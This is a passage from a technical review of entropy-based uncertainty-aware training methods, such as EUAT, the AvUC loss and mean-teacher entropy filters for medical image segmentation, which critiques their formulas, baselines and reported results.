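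The three searches brought much larger gains, each with a uA above 98% on the heart scans. But only the Bayesian search beat the rule that marks every prediction as certain, by 0.28 percentage points, or about four scans. All three searches also lowered the mean entropy of the wrong predictions, to as little as 0.222, so the remaining errors were harder to notice.

Asgharnezhad and colleagues did not run the same searches with plain cross-entropy, so it is unclear how much the entropy term contributed to these gains. Accuracy also improved by more than a percentage point, which suggests that the searches simply found better networks. For the heart scans, the searches always selected a first hidden layer of at least 215 units from a range of 64 to 256. The dropout rates seem to have mattered less. With ResNet50 features, the particle swarm gave rates of 0.15 and 0.12 and the Bayesian search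 gave 0.27 and 0.48, but uA was almost the same.

Asgharnezhad, Tabarisaadi and colleagues (2025) report a more favourable result in *A Quad-Step Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Skin Cancer Classification*. They combined features from several pretrained networks and trained the final model with an entropy loss. This model outperformed all their earlier configurations on HAM10000, in both accuracy and measures of uncertainty. However, many of those configurations used other kinds of classifier, so the loss was not the only difference. Mendes and colleagues used cross-entropy plus entropy as a baseline on four larger image sets, and it had a lower uAUC and a higher ECE than cross-entropy alone on all four.

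## Raising entropy on errors and lowering it on correct predictions

An entropy term with a fixed sign treats right and wrong predictions alike, although a useful uncertainty estimate has to differ between them. Training examples come with labels, so a program can check each prediction and choose the sign accordingly. Mendes and colleagues do this in EUAT. For an example with true class y, the loss is

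$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\ln p_y + H(\bar p) & \text{if the network classifies it correctly}\\ -\ln p_y - H(\bar p) & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

where H(p̄) is the predictive entropy from Monte Carlo dropout.

### The training procedure

1. Train the network with ordinary cross-entropy.
2. Classify every training example, and split the training set into errors and correct predictions.
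3. Keep all the errors, and draw an equally large random sample of the correct predictions.
4. Train on batches that take half their examples from each group, using the loss above.
5. After one run through both groups, return to step 2, because the new weights may have changed which examples are errors.

In the main tests, the first phase lasted 30 epochs, and the second phase (steps 2 to 5) lasted another 30. An epoch covers as many examples as the training set contains. For the second phase, Mendes and colleagues divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each gradient step, by 1,000.

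Errors appear far more often than other examples in this phase. If the network misclassifies 5% of 50,000 training images, one round trains on 2,500 errors and 2,500 correct predictions, so an epoch contains ten rounds. Each error appears ten times per epoch, while a correctly classified image appears about once every two epochs. The procedure also takes a lot of computation, since the network has to classify all 50,000 images before each round in order to train on 5,000 of them.

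### The target for an error

It is natural to assume that the loss for errors makes the network uncertain and leaves it wrong. With two classes, let p be the probability of the true class. The loss for an error and its derivative are

$$L(p) = -\ln p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p), \qquad L'(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \frac{1}{p}$$

The derivative is zero at p ≈ 0.78. Since L is convex, this is its only minimum.

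| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Loss for an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.303 | 0.325 | 1.978 |
| 0.30 | 1.204 | 0.611 | 0.593 |
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.000 |
| 0.78 | 0.248 | 0.527 | −0.278 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 0.199 | −0.147 |

On an error, the loss therefore pushes the network towards a correct prediction with less than full confidence. Below p = 0.5, both terms push towards the true class. The entropy term strengthens the correction by at most 28%, the same amount by which the every-example loss weakened it. On very confident errors, the term adds almost nothing.

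The target of 0.78 is also temporary. Once the network classifies the example correctly, the next split moves it to the other group, where the loss is lowest at p = 1. An example therefore has a high-entropy target only while the network keeps getting it wrong.

The loss can raise the entropy of the passes' mean prediction by making every pass less confident, even if the passes agree. This could help with errors that are the same on every pass, like the cough detector's false positives in *SECURE-AI*, as long as the training set contains similar errors.

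With more classes, the best prediction for an error still favours the true class and spreads the rest evenly. But there is a complication in the formula that Mendes and colleagues print, which divides the cross-entropy by K. This makes the entropy term K times as strong by comparison and changes the target considerably:

| Number of classes | Target with the usual cross-entropy | Target with cross-entropy divided by K |
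|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.17 |
| 100 | 0.28 | 0.018 |
| 1,000 | 0.18 | 0.0018 |

With 1,000 classes, a probability of 0.0018 is hardly different from the uniform 0.001. When the network makes an error, the usual version trains it toward the correct class, while the divided version would mostly push its prediction toward uniform.

The factor 1/K appears in both the first preprint by Mendes and colleagues and the published conference version. They define K as the number of input dimensions, although the sum only makes sense over classes, so they may have written the formula carelessly. They trained their networks in PyTorch, whose standard cross-entropy function does not divide by the number of classes. Their ImageNet error also fell during the second phase, which is easier to explain if the labels kept their full weight. This evidence is not conclusive, so anyone reproducing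 the method should first check the loss in their public code.

### Ambiguous and mislabelled examples

The resampling in step 3 can matter more than the entropy term. For example, a network might be unable to distinguish 100 training images, of which 80 show cats and 20 show dogs. It predicts "cat" for all of them, and its error over the whole training set is 5%. EUAT keeps all 20 errors but only about one in 19 of the correct predictions, which is about 4 of the 80. In the next round, "dog" labels outnumber "cat" labels among these images by about five to one, so the prediction moves towards "dog". If the prediction changes to "dog", the 80 cats become the errors, and resampling then moves the prediction back towards "cat".

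With enough training, the probability of "cat" would hover around 0.5 instead of settling at 0.8. The same would happen to any group of indistinguishable images in which the minority label is more common than errors are in the training set as a whole. (This assumes the network doesn't memorise the images one by one. The low learning rate also limits how far it can move in 30 epochs.)

Raising entropy on errors and lowering it on correct predictions is rather useful for flagging doubtful inputs, since it pushes every input with an above-average risk of error towards maximum entropy. But it makes the predicted probabilities and the choice of class worse. For example, a user who sees a 50/50 prediction cannot tell that 80% of such images show cats.

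Wrong labels cause a different problem. A large network eventually classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, and the remaining errors are disproportionately likely to have wrong labels. Suppose 250 of 50,000 training images are mislabeled, and a network with 99% training accuracy predicts the correct class for all 250. Then half of its 500 "errors" are actually correct predictions. EUAT would train on each of these 250 images 50 times per epoch, every time towards the wrong label. If the network eventually learned the wrong label for an image, EUAT would count that prediction as correct and lower its entropy.

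### Results on clean and noisy images

Mendes and colleagues used four image benchmarks: ImageNet, CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. All the networks were residual networks with a dropout rate of 0.3. They compared EUAT with six alternatives:

- cross-entropy alone
- cross-entropy followed by isotonic regression, which refits the probabilities on held-out data with a rising step function
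- DEUP
- an ensemble of five networks
- CALS
- cross-entropy plus entropy on every example

EUAT came first in 16 of 24 comparisons, which covered six metrics (uA, uAUC, correlation with the residuals, Wasserstein distance, ECE and error) on four benchmarks. The 16 include a tie with CALS for the lowest ECE on SVHN. EUAT had the highest uAUC and correlation on all four benchmarks. It led less consistently on the other metrics, with the best uA on two benchmarks and the lowest error only on ImageNet.

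| Benchmark | Measure | EUAT | Cross-entropy | Isotonic regression | Entropy on every example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | uAUC | 0.878 | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.786 |
| | ECE | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.274 | 0.382 |
| | Error | 0.439 | 0.513 | 0.535 | 0.524 |
| CIFAR-100 | uAUC | 0.891 | 0.774 | 0.836 | 0.740 |
| | ECE | 0.162 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.252 |
| | Error | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.312 | 0.300 |
| CIFAR-10 | uAUC | 0.921 | 0.866 | 0.893 | 0.837 |
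| | ECE | 0.018 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.052 |
| | Error | 0.099 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.102 |
| SVHN | uAUC | 0.927 | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.799 |
| | ECE | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.026 | 0.029 |
| | Error | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

EUAT treats correct predictions the same way as the every-example loss in the last column, so its advantage over that loss probably comes from how it handles errors, either because it reverses the sign for them or because it trains on them more often.

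Isotonic regression closed between about half and 70% of the uAUC gap between cross-entropy and EUAT on the three smaller benchmarks, even though it doesn't retrain the network. Some of that improvement may come from the slightly higher number of errors its networks made, since extra errors that are easy to spot can raise the uAUC. Isotonic regression didn't help on ImageNet.

Mendes and colleagues say EUAT gains more on some benchmarks because the network is less accurate there, which leaves more errors to train on. The uA figures fit this explanation, but the uAUC figures don't fit it very well. The uAUC gain over cross-entropy was 0.066 on ImageNet, where about half the predictions were wrong, and 0.086 on SVHN, where about 5% were.

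On the noisy version of CIFAR-10, EUAT again had the highest uAUC, at 0.796, ahead of the ensemble at 0.734 and cross-entropy at 0.676. It also had the lowest ECE, at 0.143, followed by CALS at 0.216. CALS had the lowest error rate, at 0.464, compared with 0.489 for EUAT. Mendes and colleagues call this a test of out-of-distribution detection, but the scores measure how well entropy separates right answers from wrong ones on noisy images, not whether it can identify an image as noisy.

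### Flipping uncertain answers

When a classifier has two classes, a user can respond to an uncertain prediction by choosing the other class. Mendes and colleagues tried this with networks that decide whether a CIFAR-10 image shows a cat. Flipping the uncertain predictions reduced EUAT's error from 0.152 to 0.139, but raised cross-entropy's from 0.152 to 0.221 and the ensemble's from 0.147 to 0.163. They conclude that flipping significantly improves only EUAT.

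Their own uA figures cast doubt on that. After flipping, a prediction is right if it was originally correct and certain, or wrong and uncertain. uA is the fraction of predictions that meet either condition, so the error after flipping must equal 1 − uA for the same network and threshold.

| Method | Error before flipping | Reported error after flipping | uA | 1 − uA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUAT | 0.152 | 0.139 | 0.861 | 0.139 |
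| Ensemble | 0.147 | 0.163 | 0.861 | 0.139 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.152 | 0.221 | 0.845 | 0.155 |
| CALS | 0.164 | 0.163 | 0.831 | 0.169 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.159 | 0.290 | 0.783 | 0.217 |
| Entropy on every example | 0.184 | 0.225 | 0.811 | 0.189 |

The two figures agree only for EUAT. With the threshold that produced its uA, the ensemble would also have reached 0.139. In their first preprint, Mendes and colleagues write that for this task they tuned the threshold "for EUAT differently", by maximising the number of predictions that are correct and certain or wrong and uncertain. If they did not tune the other methods' thresholds in the same way, the comparison was unfair to those methods.

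The same results table appears to contain a copying mistake. The ensemble and CALS have identical values, to three decimals, for the error after flipping, the F1 score, precision, and the true positive and true negative rates. Their errors before flipping differ, so at least one row is probably wrong.

Flipping can only help if more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong. In a calibrated two-class network, at most half are wrong, because the network assigns its predicted class a probability of at least 50%. If flipping helps after EUAT, the network was predicting the less likely class on those inputs. Oversampling errors could cause this, since it pushes predictions towards the minority label.

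### Adversarial training

In another set of tests, Mendes and colleagues trained the networks only on images altered by a one-step attack, which changes each pixel by up to 4/255 of its range in the direction that increases the loss. The table gives the results for EUAT and the ensemble on attacked test images.

| Benchmark | EUAT uA | Ensemble uA | EUAT uAUC | Ensemble uAUC | EUAT ECE | Ensemble ECE |
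|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.791 | 0.865 | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.268 | 0.334 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.845 | 0.901 | 0.883 | 0.881 | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| SVHN | 0.794 | 0.881 | 0.848 | 0.827 | 0.020 | 0.234 |

The ensemble had a higher uA on all three benchmarks, by 0.056 to 0.087, and a higher correlation with the residuals. The two methods ranked their errors about equally well on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10, and EUAT had the lower ECE throughout. So the ensemble was better on attacked images for a user who has to pick one threshold, but it required training and storing five networks.

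Mendes and colleagues say that neither dropout nor EUAT alone is a reliable defence against attacks. Attacks that use many steps or are designed to keep entropy low would be a harder test than this one.

### What could explain the gains

Compared with ordinary training, EUAT changes the loss, oversamples errors and lowers the learning rate a thousandfold. Mendes and colleagues report no test that removes only one of these changes, so their results don't show how much the entropy terms contribute.

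The paper does not compare EUAT with a network that gets the same resampling and low learning rate but uses only cross-entropy as its loss. The ImageNet result makes this gap serious. EUAT's error there was 43.9%, against 51.3% for cross-entropy. Lowering the learning rate late in training is a standard way to reduce a network's error, and the paper mentions doing so only for EUAT. The baseline, a ResNet-50, also had much room to improve, since a well-trained one misclassifies only about 24% of ImageNet images.

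The results also don't show whether averaging dropout passes matters. Every method except DEUP, including plain cross-entropy training, was scored with Monte Carlo dropout entropy. A version of EUAT trained and scored with the entropy of one deterministic pass might do as well.

Five of the six measures use the entropy that EUAT trains. The scores come from new images, so a higher uAUC can't result from memorising the training set. But CALS and isotonic regression aim for accurate class probabilities, so a score based on the probability of the top class might have suited them better. DEUP is also at a disadvantage because it predicts a loss that has to be rescaled before it can serve as an uncertainty.

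The way Mendes and colleagues chose which networks to score adds some doubt about their results. In their first preprint, they optimised each measure separately, reported the best value for each, and took the held-out data for isotonic regression and DEUP from the test set. In the revised version, they describe choosing networks and thresholds on a validation set of 10% of the data, yet the main results on the four benchmarks are the same to three decimals. Under either procedure, the six scores in a row can come from six different epochs, so one network may not have achieved them all. The tables also omit the spread over repeated runs, which would help readers judge small differences, such as the 0.001 by which EUAT had the lowest ECE on ImageNet.

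### Making the uncertainty confusion matrix trainable

EUAT raises the uA only indirectly. Krishnan and Tickoo (2020) had already tried to train on something close to the uA in *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization*. The uA is hard to train on directly because it is a count. A small change in the weights usually leaves every prediction in the same cell of the uncertainty confusion matrix, so the count has no useful gradient.

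Their solution, the accuracy-versus-uncertainty calibration (AvUC) loss, replaces each count with a sum of smooth scores. If the predicted class has probability c and the predictive entropy is u, the prediction adds the following score to its cell:

| | Certain (u at or below the threshold) | Uncertain (u above the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | c (1 − tanh u) | c tanh u |
| Wrong | (1 − c)(1 − tanh u) | (1 − c) tanh u |

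The function tanh squeezes the entropy into the range from 0 to 1. With the sums TC and TU for true certainty and true uncertainty, and FC and FU for false certainty and false uncertainty, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AvUC}} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{FU + FC}{TC + TU}\right)$$

With whole counts in place of the smooth scores, this term would equal −ln uA. Krishnan and Tickoo add it to the usual loss with an adjustable weight. They leave it out for the first few epochs, then set the threshold halfway between the average entropies of correct and wrong predictions. A version without a fixed threshold gave similar results but needed more computation.

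Unlike EUAT, this loss stops acting once every prediction is on the right side of the threshold. It also gives little weight to confident errors, which matter most. With two classes, a wrong and certain prediction scores 0.107 at a confidence of 0.8, 0.069 at 0.9 and 0.009 at 0.99. On its own, this term would therefore lead gradient descent to make a confident error more confident still. The probability of the predicted class, c, can't fall below 1/K, although Krishnan and Tickoo reason that it approaches 0 for wrong predictions. In practice, the cross-entropy pushes confident errors in the right direction much more strongly.

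The loss still improved calibration. For a plain CIFAR-10 network, with entropy computed from a single pass, it reduced the ECE from 4.6% to 3.4% on clean images and from 31.5% to 23.2% under the strongest corruption. Krishnan and Tickoo also used the loss to choose the constant for temperature scaling. This simpler method gave a lower ECE than training with the loss on clean images (2.1%), but a higher one under the strongest corruption (27.7%).

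The main tests of the loss used a Bayesian network that learns a Gaussian distribution for each weight. The loss improved how well entropy distinguished CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers, raising the area under the curve from 93.9% to 99.4%, where 50% is chance. Monte Carlo dropout reached 91.5% and the plain network 96.5%, but neither was trained with the new loss, so the experiment doesn't show how the loss would affect dropout. *Improving Deep Learning Model Calibration for Cardiac Applications using Deterministic Uncertainty Networks* (2024) later combined the loss with cross-entropy in heart classifiers, again with an adjustable weight.

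In *An Optimized Uncertainty-Aware Training Framework for Neural Networks*, Tabarisaadi, Khosravi and colleagues use a substitute for the uA instead of a smooth version of it. The uA rises as the entropies of correct and wrong predictions overlap less, so they estimate the density of the entropies in each group and add β times the KL divergence between the two densities to the usual loss.

The sign in their formula is puzzling because they minimise the whole loss, so a positive β would make the two densities more alike, which is the opposite of their aim. Perhaps the code subtracts the term. Even with the sign reversed, the divergence would not depend on which group has the higher entropy, so only the cross-entropy could push the network towards more entropy on errors.

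Their data sets were small, and they marked predictions as uncertain above a fixed threshold of 0.6. On 470 chest scans, some from COVID-19 patients, their method had a uA of 72% and an accuracy of 79%, while Monte Carlo dropout had a uA of 64% and an accuracy of 83%. On breast cancer data, their method had a uA of 93% and an accuracy of 94%. In both cases, marking every prediction as certain would have given their method a higher uA. On one artificial data set, Monte Carlo dropout had an accuracy of 77% and a uA of 29%. That uA is close to the error rate of 23%, which suggests that almost every prediction was above the threshold, so a different threshold might have given a very different result.

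### Successors and language models

CLUE, the later method from the same group, doesn't need to split the training set because it trains the entropy to match the cross-entropy, which is already high for a confident error and low for a confident correct answer. The entropy can't match its target exactly for bad errors, because cross-entropy has no upper limit and entropy over K classes can't exceed ln K.

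Language models offer a natural place for sign-switching losses. They predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the training text shows whether each prediction was right. Krishnan, Khanna and Tickoo (2024), in *Enhancing Trust in Large Language Models via Uncertainty-Calibrated Fine-Tuning*, use the loss

$$-c \ln(\tanh u) \ \text{ for a wrong token}, \qquad -(1-c)\ln(1 - \tanh u) \ \text{ for a correct one}$$

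where c is the probability of the model's top token and u is the entropy of its prediction. This repairs the defect in the AvUC loss. With two possible tokens, a wrong one now costs 0.32 at a confidence of 0.6 and 2.86 at 0.99. There is no separate cross-entropy term, so for a wrong token the loss does not indicate which token would have been right. There are also no dropout passes, because u comes from one ordinary run of the model.

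They fine-tuned Llama-2 models for three epochs on questions about a given passage (CoQA) and trivia questions (TriviaQA). The table compares the new loss with ordinary fine-tuning. The AUROC measures how well the average token entropy separates wrong answers from right ones, like the uAUC.

| Model and data | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, new loss | ECE, ordinary | ECE, new loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
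| Llama-2-7B, CoQA | 0.625 | 0.696 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.814 | 0.829 | 0.241 | 0.209 |
| Llama-2-13B, CoQA | 0.630 | 0.670 | 0.032 | 0.008 |
| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 0.826 | 0.830 | 0.224 | 0.137 |

The new loss did not reduce accuracy. The smaller model scored 71.1% on TriviaQA with the new loss, 65.3% with ordinary fine-tuning and 70.5% with no fine-tuning, so part of the benefit was avoiding the damage that ordinary fine-tuning caused. Token entropy also became much better at detecting biomedical questions, which were unlike the fine-tuning data, with an AUROC of 0.903 instead of 0.783. These results, averaged over three runs, suggest that a loss of this type can work without averaging passes, although nobody has directly compared versions with and without averaging.

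Other training methods for language models move entropy in only one direction. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) proposes lowering it on every demonstration when a problem has many correct solutions, as in mathematics or programming. Cross-entropy rewards copying the one solution in the training data, but the goal on such problems is to produce any solution that passes a check.

Reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers can still make a model's confidence less informative. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training with GRPO, a method that scores each answer relative to others for the same question. The model became more confident overall, but the gap in average probability between correct and incorrect answers shrank. It shrank further when training used only tokens from answers that scored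 at least as well as the average. This fits the idea behind EUAT that errors need their own training signal.

*From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) instead used reinforcement learning to train a model to report its uncertainty, with targets derived from entropy. On general knowledge questions, the ECE fell from 42.0% to 7.2%, and the AUROC for detecting errors rose from 51.9% to 81.5%. A reward based on the Brier score, which doesn't use entropy, reached a slightly higher AUROC of 83.4%. On school mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on, the two had almost equal AUROCs (66.7% and 66.9%), but the ECE was 3.2% with the entropy targets and 33.3% with the Brier reward. The entropy targets therefore gave better calibrated uncertainty than the Brier reward on unfamiliar problems, but were no better at distinguishing errors from correct answers.

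## Using entropy to decide what the network learns from

The losses in the last two sections train the network to change its own entropy. Other methods treat the entropy as a fixed number and use it to choose which targets the network trains on, or how much to weight each target. No gradient passes through this number, so the software can discard the intermediate results of each stochastic pass, and memory use need not grow with T.

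Most of these methods belong to semi-supervised learning, which combines a few labelled examples with many unlabelled ones. An expert needs several hours to outline the blood vessels in one brain scan, so hospitals have far more scans than outlines. A network can use its own predictions as targets for the unlabelled scans, but some of those predictions are wrong. An entropy filter is meant to exclude them.

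### The uncertainty-aware mean teacher

The best-known filter comes from Yu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-aware Self-ensembling Model for Semi-supervised 3D Left Atrium Segmentation*. The task is to outline the left atrium, a chamber of the heart, by classifying every voxel (a three-dimensional pixel) as inside or outside it. Their method extends the mean teacher, a pair of networks with the same architecture. The student learns by gradient descent, while the teacher's weights θ′ are a running average of the student's weights θ:

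$$\theta'_t = 0.99\,\theta'_{t-1} + 0.01\,\theta_t$$

About half of the teacher therefore comes from the student's last 69 training steps. Each step works as follows:

1. Take two labelled and two unlabelled scans, and compute the student's ordinary loss on the labelled ones.
2. Run the teacher eight times on each scan, with dropout on and fresh random noise added to the scan each time.
3. Average the eight predictions for each voxel, and compute the predictive entropy.
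4. Keep only the voxels whose entropy is below a threshold.
5. Compute a consistency loss, which is the mean squared difference between the teacher's and the student's predictions on those voxels.
6. Update the student on both losses, then update the teacher's running average.

If u_v is the entropy at voxel v, τ the threshold, and f′ and f the predictions of teacher and student, the consistency loss is

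$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{\sum_v \mathbb{1}[u_v < \tau]\;\lVert f'_v - f_v\rVert^2}{\sum_v \mathbb{1}[u_v < \tau]}$$

where the indicator 𝟙 is 1 for a voxel that passes the filter and 0 otherwise. Because the formula divides by the number of voxels kept, a strict filter doesn't shrink the loss. It makes each remaining voxel count for more. The weight of the whole term rises from almost zero to 0.1 during training, so the labelled scans dominate at first.

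The threshold rises too, from three quarters of ln 2 to ln 2, the maximum entropy for two classes. Rougé, Conze and colleagues (2024), in *Guidelines for Cerebrovascular Segmentation*, write out the schedule, where s is the share of training completed:

$$\tau(s) = \ln 2\,\Bigl(\tfrac{3}{4} + \tfrac{1}{4}\,e^{-5(1-s)^2}\Bigr)$$

With two classes, the entropy determines the probability of the more likely class. When the class probabilities are 0.785 and 0.215, the entropy is 0.520 nats, three quarters of ln 2.

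| Share of training completed | Threshold (nats) | Lowest probability of the winning class |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.52 | 0.785 |
| 50% | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.50 |

The filter therefore keeps only voxels whose winning class has a probability above about 0.785 at first, and nearly all voxels by the end. The doubtful voxels it adds later lie mostly along the edge of the atrium and near the large blood vessels. With only two classes, a threshold on confidence would select the same voxels.

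### Results with and without the filter

Yu and colleagues trained on 80 scans, using the outlines of only 16 in their main comparison, and tested on 20. The table shows their results as they added the components one at a time. The Hausdorff distance measures how far the predicted outline deviates from the true one, and the 95% version leaves out the largest 5% of deviations.

| Training | Dice (%) | 95% Hausdorff distance (voxels) |
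|---|---|---|
| 16 labelled scans, no dropout | 84.13 | 17.93 |
| 16 labelled scans, dropout | 86.03 | 14.26 |
| Plus 64 unlabelled scans, plain mean teacher | 88.23 | 10.64 |
| Plus the entropy filter | 88.88 | 7.32 |
| All 80 scans labelled, dropout | 91.14 | 5.75 |

The filter raised the Dice score by 0.65 points, after gains of 2.20 from the plain mean teacher and 1.90 from adding dropout to the network. Its effect on the Hausdorff distance looks much larger, a drop from the plain mean teacher's 10.64 to 7.32, but another result casts doubt on it. Applying the filtered consistency loss only to the unlabelled scans gave a Dice score of 88.83 and a distance of 10.04, close to the 10.64 without the filter. Unreliable targets should do the most damage on unlabelled scans, so the filter should have helped there. With 20 test scans and no repeated runs, the drop to 7.32 may be partly luck.

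Two other groups have since trained the mean teacher with and without the filter, and the table below gives their Dice scores. The left-atrium and prostate results come from *Uncertainty-Guided Cross Attention Ensemble Mean Teacher for Semi-Supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (Karri, Biswas and colleagues, 2024). The other three, each averaged over three runs, come from *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Co-training for Semi-supervised Medical Image Segmentation* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2021).

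| Data | Labelled part | Mean teacher | With entropy filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left atrium | 4 scans | 83.97 | 78.23 |
| Left atrium | 8 scans | 86.15 | 85.81 |
| Left atrium | 16 scans | 89.01 | 88.13 |
| Prostate | 5 scans | 61.57 | 62.16 |
| Prostate | 9 scans | 66.04 | 65.67 |
| Prostate | 18 scans | 67.36 | 68.43 |
| Heart chambers and muscle | 20% | 78.56 | 81.58 |
| Grey matter of the spinal cord | 30 images | 49.13 | 39.82 |
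| Spleen | 4 patients | 82.25 | 84.07 |

The filter did better in four comparisons and worse in five. Karri and colleagues write that it outperformed the plain mean teacher on the left atrium, but in their own results it did worse at all three amounts of labelled data. Yu and colleagues had found an improvement on the same scans.

The biggest loss was on the spinal cord, where the labelled images came from one hospital and the test images from two others. The teacher may have made confident but wrong predictions on images from unfamiliar scanners, although Zheng and colleagues did not check this. On the spleen, the filter improved the Dice score but worsened the Hausdorff distance from 9.4 to 15.5 mm.

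Rougé and colleagues compared five semi-supervised methods, including the mean teacher with and without the filter, on two collections of brain-vessel scans, using between 1 and 18 labelled scans. All five beat training on the labelled scans alone. On one collection, the filtered mean teacher improved the Dice score, which ranges from 0 to 1, by 0.04 over labelled-only training with one labelled scan and by 0.009 with nine. But they found no significant difference among the five methods. They gave the consistency loss a final weight of only 0.01, so the filter may have had little influence on training.

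### More than two classes

In *On the pitfalls of entropy-based uncertainty for multi-class semi-supervised segmentation*, Van Waerebeke, Lodygensky and Dolz (2022) argue that entropy is the wrong score when there are more than two classes. Their counterexample presents three invented cases of how the class probabilities for one voxel vary over repeated passes. Class 4 has the highest average probability in all three.

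In the first case, the probabilities of class 4 hardly overlap with those of any other class, so class 4 has the highest probability on nearly every pass. In the second, the probabilities of classes 3 and 4 overlap heavily, so it is unclear which class is more likely, yet the entropy is lower than in the first case. The third case has the same average probabilities as the second, and therefore the same entropy, but a very different spread, which mutual information would reflect.

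With nine classes, an entropy filter can reject a voxel with a clear top class and keep one that is nearly tied. Suppose one voxel has a mean probability of 0.52 for its top class and 0.06 for each of the other eight, while another has 0.52 for its top class, 0.48 for the runner-up and 0 for the rest. Their entropies are 1.69 and 0.69 nats. If the threshold starts at three quarters of the maximum entropy, as in the two-class method, it is 0.75 × ln 9 = 1.65 nats, so the filter rejects the first voxel and keeps the second.

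Whether this is a mistake depends on how accurate the probabilities are. If they are calibrated, the top class is right 52% of the time for both voxels, whatever the runner-up's probability. The nearly tied prediction is the better target by squared error because it rules out seven classes. Its expected squared distance from the true label is 0.50, compared with 0.70 for the other. The counterexample therefore proves that entropy doesn't measure the gap between the top two classes or the variation between passes, but experiments are needed to show whether a filter should use them.

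Van Waerebeke and colleagues tested an alternative on brain scans of newborn babies. For each voxel, they collect the probabilities of the top two classes over all passes into two histograms with ten bins each, h and g, and compute the Bhattacharyya divergence between them:

$$D = -\ln \sum_{b=1}^{10} \sqrt{h_b\, g_b}$$

This is zero when the histograms are identical and infinite when they share no bin. (Their formula sets the uncertainty equal to D, which would make the best-separated voxels the most uncertain. The code presumably reverses the order.)

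The training set had 3 labelled and 331 unlabelled scans, with nine classes of tissue, and the test set had 105 scans.

| Training | Dice (%) | 95% Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 labelled scans only | 89.35 | 3.39 |
| Mean teacher, entropy filter | 89.72 | 3.20 |
| Mean teacher, divergence filter | 92.12 | 2.32 |
| All 334 scans labelled | 96.58 | 1.19 |

Adding 331 unlabelled scans improved the Dice score by 0.37 points with the entropy filter and by 2.77 points with the divergence. Two other divergences reached Dice scores of 91.69 and 91.79, so the advantage doesn't depend on one particular formula. A related method that combines entropy with the uncertainty of the learned features scored 88.47, which is worse than using no unlabelled scans. Its score rose to 90.44 with the divergence.

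This is good evidence that the divergence filter beat the entropy filter on these scans. It is weaker evidence that the entropy filter did harm, because Van Waerebeke and colleagues did not include a mean teacher without a filter. If an unfiltered one also reached about 92%, the entropy filter would have lowered performance, but if it reached about 89.5%, the filter would only have failed to help.

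They also don't give the threshold. If they kept the two-class range of 0.52 to 0.69, the filter would have been very strict for nine classes and would have rejected the nearly tied voxel above. The poor result would then have a different cause from the one in the counterexample.

One data set can't show that the number of classes is the problem either. Zheng and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since the filter helped on the heart scans, which have four classes, and performed worst on the spinal cord, where the network only separates grey matter from everything else. The newborn study's result could also depend on which three labelled scans it used, since it reports only one selection. Rougé and colleagues repeated their training with nine different selections because results depend so much on the selection when there are few labelled scans.

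### Weights instead of a threshold

A threshold can keep one voxel and discard another when their entropies are 0.51 and 0.53. Karri and colleagues avoid this by keeping every voxel and multiplying its consistency loss by exp(−u), where u is the predictive entropy. With K classes, the weight ranges from 1 for a fully certain prediction to 1/K for a uniform one. The correction is mild for separating an organ from its background, because K is 2 and even a voxel on which the network is completely undecided keeps half of the full weight. With 100 classes, the lowest weight would be 0.01.

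In their ablation on the left atrium, the weights raised the Dice score from 85.23 to 85.89 with 4 labelled scans, from 87.03 to 88.16 with 8, and from 89.02 to 89.73 with 16. They also reduced the Hausdorff distance each time. But using the weights requires a second phase of training, which may account for some of the gain. Also, the plain mean teacher's Dice score with 16 labelled scans is 89.01 in one of their tables and 87.89 in another, a bigger difference than the weights made with that many scans.

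Zheng and colleagues use entropy in opposite directions depending on whether a label exists. They train two networks on different parts of the labelled data and reward them for agreeing on the unlabelled data. On labelled images, they multiply the loss for each pixel by its entropy, so that the network concentrates on difficult pixels. On unlabelled images, uncertain pixels count for less. (The printed weight for unlabelled pixels is −0.7(u + 2), which is always negative and would reward disagreement. With u − 2 in the bracket, it would fall from 1.40 for a certain prediction to 0.43 for a uniform one over four classes, which is probably what they intended.)

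On the heart scans, the two networks had an average Dice score of 85.24 without weighting. Weighting only the unlabelled pixels raised it to 87.18, weighting only the labelled ones raised it to 87.88, and weighting both raised it to 88.07. Weighting the labelled pixels alone therefore gave most of the benefit. High entropy at those pixels means that the networks have something to learn, and the label provides the correct class.

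However, weighting the labelled loss by entropy can make a more confident error count for less, even though the label shows that it is wrong. If the network gives a wrong class a probability of 0.6, the cross-entropy is 0.92 and the entropy 0.67, so the weighted loss is 0.62. If it gives the wrong class 0.99, the cross-entropy rises to 4.61 but the entropy falls to 0.06, so the weighted loss is only 0.26.

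### Selecting pseudo-labels

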